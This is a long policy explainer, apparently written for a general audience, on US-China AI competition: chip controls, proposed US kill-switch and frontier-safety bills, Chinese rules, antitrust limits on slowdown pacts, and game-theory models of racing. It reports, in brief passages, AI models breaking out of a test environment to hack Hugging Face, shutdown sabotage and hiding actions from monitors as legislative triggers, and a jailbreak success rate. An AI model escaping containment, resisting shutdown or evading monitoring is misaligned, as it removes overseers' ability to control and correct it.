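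**The Chip Security Act** targets smuggling by requiring safeguards such as a way to check an exported chip's location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has also approved this bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*). Location checks could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to Shenzhen, but not that someone in Shenzhen was renting it while it stayed in Malaysia.

The Remote Access Security Act, from New York Republican Michael Lawler, has passed the House. It would extend export-control law to remote access, which would give BIS's data-center rule a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a later administration to return to the 2009 position. Senators are also considering bills on license reviews and chip tracking, and one that would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

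The fiscal 2027 NDAA is an obvious bill to attach these measures to, and in mid-October the two chambers still had to negotiate its final text. A chip provision in one chamber's version may not reach the final law. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before Chinese ones. The Senate put it into its defense bill in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final law that December.

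## Can domestic safety laws or agreements between firms slow the race?

Domestic safety laws could slow the race a little, but the laws in force in late 2026 were written for other purposes. American state laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, and China's national rules mostly control what chatbots tell the public. Congress is considering bills that would let the government halt a dangerous model. American companies could also agree to slow down, but antitrust law makes that risky, and the agreement wouldn't bind their Chinese rivals.

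### What can a safety law require?

The mildest safety laws require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a Washington think tank.

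A law can also make developers test a model before release. Some such laws only require the developer to report the results, while stricter ones forbid release if the model fails. An executive order that Trump signed in 2026 does neither, because it makes government access to unreleased models voluntary, as Quartz (2026) reported. Dario Amodei argued in June that the order should go further and require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

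Security rules that aim to prevent the theft of model weights matter to the race because anyone who steals the weights has the whole model. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would use the Pentagon's buying power to protect weights. Companies with military AI contracts worth at least $100 million would have to disclose who can access their models' weights and report a theft within 72 hours. The security guidance would be voluntary.

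### Who could stop a dangerous model?

The US government has already used a law written for another purpose to take a frontier model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Three proposals would create a power meant for such cases.

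| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could stop a model | the secretary of commerce | the secretary of homeland security | a federal court, if Commerce asks |
| On what showing | a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | a listed incident has already happened, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown | a foreseeable and imminent risk on the same scale, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
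| Status | introduced 23 July 2026, still pending in late October | introduced 23 July 2026 | never introduced; Anthropic is revising it |

#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), written by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would give the secretary of commerce the fastest route to stopping a model before anyone is hurt. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination alone. The order would last up to 45 days, and during that time courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable. Disobeying either order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could face up to ten years in prison.

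In return, the act would bar any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose.

Most of the act's everyday duties depend on a developer's size. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need continuous checks by a licensed outside evaluator. If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Department. No developer would need permission to release a model.

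The act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it can miss models from competitors that train efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking was trained with about one twenty-fourth of that, so the act wouldn't cover it even if Moonshot sold it in the United States. Commerce could raise the threshold but not lower it, so increasingly capable models could fall outside the law as training becomes more efficient.

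Under the act, an order against a model would extend to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them, so it wouldn't bind a Chinese distiller working alone.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical means to shut their models down. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill days after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. If the Department of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, it could order a shutdown or a milder step, such as suspending certain accounts. A company that ignored the order could face fines of up to $20 million a day.

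Waiting for an incident is a serious weakness if the first one could be a catastrophe. But some of the listed incidents are much less serious than anything in the FRONTIER Act. A model hiding an action from its monitoring system would qualify, even if the action did no damage. That would let the department act on a warning sign, though it could also justify an order over fairly minor misbehavior.

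The bill may not cover the hack that its supporters cite. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking part in an internal evaluation when they broke out of their test environment. The government could argue that the test ended when the models escaped, but the bill's text leaves this unclear. A shutdown order also couldn't recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

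#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. To block a model, Commerce would have to make its case before a judge, who would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, notes that the judge would have to weigh the harm an order would do to the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

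The evaluators would be weaker too, because they could certify themselves instead of applying for a license. Developers could then choose the least demanding evaluator. The draft also gives Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators later.

However, requiring a judge makes it harder for a government to halt a model in order to punish a company it dislikes. Commerce had taken Anthropic's models offline in June without going to court, and the company was fighting the Pentagon over its designation as a supply-chain risk. But a hearing takes time, and there may not be much if the risk is imminent. The FRONTIER Act also allows judicial review, though only after the model has stopped running, which seems better when the risk is mass death.

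Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both override state laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June, Anthropic wanted those laws to stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous, according to Quartz. After the draft leaked, the company admitted that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

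None of these proposals was close to becoming law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Congressional sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) said that only a Senate bill still in preparation had a chance of becoming law before 2027. Its sponsors include the Republican majority leader, John Thune. On 19 November three House members released another outline, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

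### What does China require of its own developers?

China already requires a model to pass a national test before the public can use it, which Congress has only debated. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must generally complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had registered.

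The test mainly concerns speech. The regulator's 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The developer samples at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of the harmless ones. If a provider seriously breaks the rules, the regulator can order it to suspend the service without first going to court.

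Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible to users, while others go into the file's metadata.

These rules leave out much of what worries people about frontier models. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public, so a developer could run a dangerous model internally without registering it. The measures regulate services and don't expressly cover publishing a model's weights.

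Chinese regulators do discuss more extreme risks. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, covers loss of control and help with biological and nuclear weapons, but it is only guidance. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. Neither sets a level of danger at which a developer must stop training or withhold a model.

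### Does safety law hand the lead to the other side?

The United States could lose its lead if safety laws bind only American companies. The White House wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard and argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development at all because such development affects foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would instead keep the United States "the global leader in AI" by giving developers clear rules and covering only the largest, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

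The cost of compliance is a weak argument against such laws. If a company hired 200 people solely to comply with the FRONTIER Act, at $500,000 each a year including overheads, it would spend $100 million a year. A company in the act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so compliance would add at most 3% to that spending. The real cost may be lower, because developers already do some of the work. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly on the grounds that it formalized what leading companies were already doing.

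A delay could matter more. Kimi K3 was 133 days behind the leading American models when Moonshot released it. A mandatory two-week test would use up about a tenth of a lead that size, and a three-month test about two-thirds.

Even that overstates the loss, because the developer can keep training its next model while the government tests the current one. A later release therefore doesn't necessarily mean slower research. Chinese distillers also have to wait for the release. The developer does lose revenue during the delay, along with whatever it would have learned from customers.

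#### Have rules delayed releases?

Rules have delayed some releases, though usually in one market. Baidu unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but didn't open it to the whole Chinese public until 31 August, two weeks after the registration rules took effect. In July 2024, Meta complained that regulation in the European Union was unpredictable and withheld a new model that could process images there, though it went ahead elsewhere.

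Neither case shows that a law slowed a country's progress at the frontier. China kept its registration system, and its developers still went from 14 months behind GPT-4 to a few months behind in 2026. American developers released several record-setting models in the first 11 months of SB 53. But that law requires little beyond disclosure, so it can't show what a long mandatory test would do. A stronger law could also restrict more than its designers intend, as happened when Commerce's action against Fable 5 stopped all users although it was meant to stop only some.

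#### What does it cost to skip precautions?

An accident can delay a company longer than a test would. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash. Cruise then halted its driverless cars across the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, while Cruise's rival Waymo kept expanding.

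A frontier developer might recover from an accident more easily than Cruise, since Cruise's handling of its accident made things worse. OpenAI kept releasing models after the Hugging Face hack, so an accident doesn't always set a developer back. The argument from accidents is strongest for disasters large enough to make governments shut down a whole industry.

A law can also ease the race among American companies, which is closer than the race with China, because it can delay all of them equally. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic warned that without such a law, developers would face growing pressure to cut back their safety programs.

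Two countries can restrain their own developers in similar ways without signing an agreement. Neither the United States nor China allows doctors to start pregnancies with gene-edited embryos, though no treaty between them forbids it. Congress has blocked the Food and Drug Administration from considering such work since 2015, and China made it a crime in 2021. Frontier AI is a harder case because it promises far more money and military power. Each government would have to believe that the other was enforcing its law, and either could quietly stop enforcing its own. But neither has to negotiate before passing a law, and each can start with precautions it would want even if the other never followed.

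### Can rival firms agree to slow down?

Any company may slow down on its own, but agreeing with a competitor to do so could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to limit output. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to release no new model for six months would closely resemble such an agreement. Customers who prove that an illegal agreement cost them money can recover three times their losses.

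A safety motive isn't much of a defense for an agreement that restricts competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let competitors restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous. The Justice Department has also challenged agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 it sued the large American carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

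Agreements between companies on safety practices carry less antitrust risk than agreements on the pace of development. Companies can often write a common testing standard or share warnings about a security flaw, because this needn't keep anyone from releasing a product. The voluntary accord of 29 September 2026, which includes audits and board scrutiny, is mostly of this kind. But Trump's signature doesn't exempt it from antitrust law, since the Supreme Court held in 1940 that informal government approval is no defense. If Congress made the same audits compulsory, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that complied would be obeying a law.

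#### The lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. They claimed that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press story *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Speeches alone are weak evidence of an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, and similar behavior isn't enough. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI also all released stronger models that autumn, which weakens the plaintiffs' case. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about safety talks with other firms.

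Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold such talks. Sam Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. The two positions are compatible, because companies can work on testing standards and incident warnings without a waiver, while a joint pause would probably need one.

Congress granted a similar exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. But such protection can be fragile. Political objections have held up a long-term renewal of the act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

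The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. With guidance, companies would know which talks the government considers harmless, and it is easier to correct than a statute if companies abuse it. But it doesn't bind private plaintiffs, such as the customers who sued in September.

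#### Why Chinese developers would stay free

An agreement between American companies would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. If the American companies agreed to wait six months, the two Chinese companies could catch up in that time, based on mid-2026 figures, unless they need new American models to copy.

Some Chinese companies have joined voluntary agreements. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves, but there was no penalty for breaking the promise.

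A firmer agreement that included Chinese companies would face obstacles under competition law in both countries. China's Anti-Monopoly Law expressly forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, although it allows exceptions in the public interest. Beijing could grant such an exception and Washington could grant a waiver, but both governments would then be taking part in the bargain.

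## When does bargaining work better than acting alone?

Bargaining works better than acting alone when both countries believe that racing could well end in disaster, or when each can check on the other. If they think the danger is small and can't check, each has reason to race whatever the other promises. People who want to extend the American lead before negotiating disagree with those who want to negotiate now mostly about how large the danger is, how long a lead would last, and whether pressure makes Beijing more willing to deal.

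### A two-country game

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race toward a far more powerful AI or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth 0. If both hold back, they get 5 each. If either races, there is a probability p of a disaster in which each country loses 20, whoever caused it. If both race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning.

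A country that races alone wins unless there is a disaster, so it can expect

10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

If both countries race, each expects a payoff of 5(1 − p) − 20p, or 5 − 25p. A country that holds back while the other races can only lose, and expects −20p.

| What a country and its rival do | Payoff at p = 0.1 | Payoff at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 5 | 5 |
| The country races alone | 7 | 1 |
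| Both race | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| The country holds back, its rival races | −2 | −6 |

When the risk is 10%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 5 if the rival holds back, and 2.5 instead of −2 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2.5 each, although both would prefer the 5 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

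A 30% risk turns the game into a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. Racing against a rival that holds back now has a payoff of only 1, so neither country wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back. But racing is still the better response to a rival that races, so two countries that distrust each other can both end up racing, with a payoff of −2.5.

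The switch comes at p = 1/6, or about 17%, where 10 − 30p equals 5. Above that risk, a country should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. The countries need less trust in each other when both think the race is more dangerous. The confidence required is (1 − p)/(5p), which is 80% when the risk is 20%, 47% when it is 30%, and 20% when it is 50%.

The switching point also depends on how bad a disaster would be. If the loss is D instead of 20, the switching point is p = 5/(10 + D), which is 10% for a loss of 40 and under 5% for a loss of 100. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%. For anyone who accepts that estimate and thinks extinction is more than four times as bad as winning is good, the race is already a stag hunt.

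### What laws, controls and agreements change

A safety law that binds only American developers commits the United States to holding back. If the risk is 10%, China races, the American payoff falls from 2.5 to −2, and China's rises to 7. But if the risk is 30% and Beijing agrees, China does best by holding back too, and both countries' payoffs rise from −2.5 to 5 without negotiation. The law is a gamble because if the risk is 30% but Beijing thinks it is 10%, China races and the American payoff is −6.

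Chip controls, by contrast, change each side's chance of winning the race, but they don't reduce the risk of disaster unless the United States uses its advantage to be more careful. If controls raise the American chance of winning a two-sided race from 50% to 80% and the risk of disaster is 10%, the United States can expect 5.2 from racing, slightly more than from mutual restraint, so it has no reason to bargain. If the risk is 30%, the United States can expect −0.4 and China −4.6. Both would still prefer an agreement, but China needs it more, so the controls strengthen the American bargaining position.

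An agreement with checks can succeed where a one-sided law fails, because inspectors may detect cheating early enough for the other country to start racing too. With a 10% risk, a country that cheats gets 7 if it goes undetected and 2.5 if inspectors catch it, so cheating is worse than complying once the chance of detection exceeds 44%. With a 5% risk, that chance has to exceed 74%. When the risk is above one-sixth, neither side is tempted to cheat, and checks are useful mainly for reassurance.

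Distillation can also turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose the losing country can copy enough of the winner's model to get a payoff of 4, which leaves the winner with 6. Racing alone at a 10% risk then yields 3.4, less than the 5 from mutual restraint. Copying reduces what either country gains by coming first, though American officials treat it as a reason to compete harder. Distillation wouldn't favor restraint if a lead of a few months were enough for a decisive military advantage, because the loser would copy the model too late.

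#### What the game leaves out

The payoffs are invented, and real governments have more than two options and choose repeatedly. A country can hold back this year and race next year if its rival does, which makes restraint easier to sustain than in a single round. But each country has several competing developers, and one of them can undermine the agreement. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who co-wrote *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), warns that a single major developer's defection would leave almost as much risk as before.

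In the game, the risk of disaster is also no higher when both countries race than when only one does. If each racer instead adds an independent 30% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 51% when both race. Racing against a rival that is also racing then yields −7.75, compared with −6 for holding back. If the independent risk per racer is above 20%, a country does better by holding back even if its rival never does, so passing a one-sided safety law would be in its own interest.

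### Leads, hostility and secrecy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competitors who choose how careful to be, not just whether to race. Each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, and its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster otherwise. The teams' *enmity* toward one another is e. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

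When everyone's capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A longer lead and less hostility therefore have the same effect. People who want to extend the American lead are trying to raise Δ, while those who want to negotiate are trying to lower e.

A policy can change both the lead and enmity. A lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6 give a safety level of 0.5. If new chip controls widen the lead to 0.4 and nothing else changes, safety rises to 0.67. But if the controls also raise enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.44, below its starting level.

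In the model, secrecy about capabilities can lower the risk of disaster. With two maximally hostile teams, and capabilities that vary twice as much as precautions can, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. This is a reason for an agreement to check compliance without revealing how close the other side is. More competitors also usually increase the risk, and both countries have several developers near the frontier.

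*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race or pause. It sets the risk from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers. This is just under the one-sixth in the game above. But it varies the harm from a disaster, the size of the leader's advantage and what the winner gains.

Racing is the only stable outcome when the states are nearly level and don't consider disaster very bad. If they consider it worse, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each state does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If they consider it worse still, both pause whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake, which is what American opponents of a pause fear. Pausing is easier when the winner's prize is smaller or when there is doubt that anyone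 can build superintelligence. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but their model also produces racing under many conditions.

Whether a model produces a prisoner's dilemma depends a lot on how it treats disaster. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out the harm from a shared disaster, so pausing alone can only make a country less secure. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careless developers are faster but bear the risk themselves, as Cruise did with its driverless taxis. This assumption fits product failures better than an AI that escapes human control, which would also threaten the careful country.

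### Who wants what?

#### Extend the lead first

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the most detailed case for this, arguing that Washington could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, offshore rentals and distillation. The paper argues that close competition would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. A long lead would give democracies time to set rules, and talks with China would go best if the United States was far ahead. Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's national security policy, had already told senators in December 2025 that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important factor Washington could control in keeping China from catching up.

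The paper also argues that it matters who wins, because Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. In US government tests with a common jailbreak, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The two-country game leaves out this difference because it assigns the same risk to both countries.

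Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more worried about losing the AI race to China than about an accident. In June he called China getting ahead America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He sees no contradiction in having also led the push for talks with China, because he thinks America's lead makes them possible.

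Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, and how China would react to an overwhelming American lead. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Anthropic partly concedes his point about winning. In its paper, it expects an ongoing contest with no finish line, in which falling behind for a while would do less harm than losing a race outright.

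#### Bargain now

Chinese officials want cooperation on AI risks without American restrictions. At the White House in September, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Ten days earlier, after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace and tighter chip controls, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Beijing's best argument is that a country has little reason to accept limits from a rival openly trying to hold it back, since the limits might be another way to do that.

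Researchers who favor limits usually want stricter ones than Beijing does. In March 2024, Chinese computer scientists including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin met in Beijing with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other Western colleagues. They agreed on red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. Hinton and Bengio also signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

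The strongest argument from supporters of bargaining is about timing. An uncontrolled AI would harm both countries, so both can want limits even if they dislike each other. Those limits are useful only if they are in place before the dangerous system is built. If the two governments wait until one has a commanding lead, they may have no time left to negotiate.

#### Deter rather than ban

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a third approach. They expect that if a country came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage it, with methods ranging from cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that governments should make the threat clear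 and predictable so that no country attempts such dominance, while also keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists.

Deterrence doesn't require either side to trust the other's promises. In the game with a 10% risk, suppose sabotage would stop a lone racer before it could win or cause a disaster, leaving it with nothing. A 29% chance of successful sabotage is then enough to make racing worse than restraint.

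But the threat has to be credible, and the rival has to notice the attempt in time. AI progress is spread over many companies and data centers, and much of it comes from better methods, which are harder to see than buildings. Once a developer has published a model's weights, destroying a data center doesn't remove them. A mistaken or premature attack could also start a war between nuclear powers. Since American developers are ahead, their data centers would be the most likely targets, which makes it hard to combine this approach with pursuing a commanding lead.

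#### Sell chips to keep China dependent

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang argued for years that American companies should compete in China so that the many AI researchers there would keep building on American technology. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said more bluntly that the aim was to sell China enough chips, though not the best ones, to get its developers "addicted".

Developers write much of their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes work. Engineers who do that work also find and fix faults in Huawei's products, which helps Huawei's next customer. Each Nvidia sale in China delays the switch and these improvements. Allowing sales also lets Washington threaten to stop them later, which it can't do once it has banned them.

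Selling American chips to keep China dependent on them works only if China is willing to be dependent. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few H200s as it tried to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Anthropic's paper cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who thought American chips would be a huge help and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's move to self-sufficiency. If that executive is right, the sales would give China more compute now without making it dependent for long.

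### How dangerous do the two governments think racing is?

Governments act on the risk they believe in, and neither Washington nor Beijing behaves as if it believes the risk is above one-sixth. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing dismissed the call to slow down.

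These beliefs can change. Leicht and Singer think China's position reflects its rivalry with the United States and may shift as its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If so, sharing evidence about accidents could help bargaining more than further argument over terms, since it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Many people in the industry are already worried, and nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to slow automated AI development.

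### How long would a lead last?

A country can slow down and stay ahead only if its lead is long enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If American developers worked at half speed for two years while China kept its pace, they would use up 12 months of lead. That is more than the United States had in 2026 by Epoch AI's measure, and it is the bottom of the range Anthropic hopes for.

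Blocking distillation might not lengthen the lead enough. Even Chhabra's estimate of the lead without copying starts at only 12 months, and Fedasiuk expects ending the distillation campaigns to slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Waiting can get a country better terms if its lead is growing, but the country should settle early if its lead is shrinking.

But waiting is also dangerous. Anthropic's paper describes a commanding lead by 2028, but in September 2026 Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right, the worst risks will come before that lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) therefore supports coordinating with China on safety now, while "holding the line on export controls". He still rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

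### Does pressure bring Beijing to the table?

Bessent told CNBC during the May 2026 summit in Beijing that he didn't think China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Events since then fit his view fairly well, or at least show that pressure hasn't stopped the two governments from talking. Beijing agreed to the September dialogue despite the chip controls, and the Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the November rule.

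Talking commits Beijing to little, though, and none of this shows that pressure can get it to accept a burdensome limit. Pressure can also end talks, as in July 2024, when China suspended arms control discussions with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Amodei's September essay asked for slower development and for tighter controls on chips, smuggling and offshore data centers. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the reaction in China was to treat the whole plan as containment. A request to slow down is harder to believe when it comes with measures that slow only one side.

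The history of nuclear arms control doesn't support the idea that talks go best when one side is far ahead. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, it proposed international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly comparable.

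Pressure seems to have helped in the 1980s. NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985, and two years later both sides agreed to scrap all their missiles of that type. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered at least as much as the missiles. NATO had also offered from the start to give up its missiles in exchange for a deal, so Moscow could gain something by coming back.

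### Should Washington be willing to trade chip controls?

Amodei would keep the controls whatever happens in the safety talks. His company considers compute China's main weakness, and the controls protect the lead even if talks fail. Another argument for keeping them is that Beijing could break a promise to hold back within days, while Washington couldn't recall chips it had already let China receive.

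The argument for trading is that Xi wants looser chip controls but has no reason to concede anything if Washington will never lift them. In the game with a 10% risk, China gains 2 by racing against a restrained United States, so an offer worth more than 2 to China would make restraint its better choice, provided Washington could withdraw the offer if China raced. Washington has already loosened the controls for much less than Chinese restraint, allowing H200 sales in return for a share of the proceeds, without any Chinese commitment on AI safety.

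If Washington does trade, rented computing time would be safer to offer than chips. The government could use its licenses for offshore data centers to let Chinese developers rent a set amount of compute for as long as Beijing kept its side of an agreement. If Beijing broke it, the data centers could cut off access the same day. China would keep any models it had already trained there but lose access to the hardware for training new ones.

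## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Both have also said that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they also agreed at a meeting in November 2026 to keep humans involved in major military operations, but official Chinese accounts of the meeting don't mention this. The two governments have announced no agreement on the pace of AI development, on chips or on distillation.

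None of these commitments is in a treaty. The firmest are in nearly identical texts that both governments published. Others rest on similar public statements by the two sides, or on one official's account of a private conversation, which the other government doesn't have to confirm.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a matter of national security and technology risk. Tarun Chhabra, who now works at Anthropic, helped lead the American side. China's Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side, and in Geopolitechs' view, Beijing valued the talks mainly as a way to steady the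 wider relationship, much like earlier talks on climate.

The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed. In separate accounts of the meeting, the United States raised China's misuse of AI and China protested against American restrictions.

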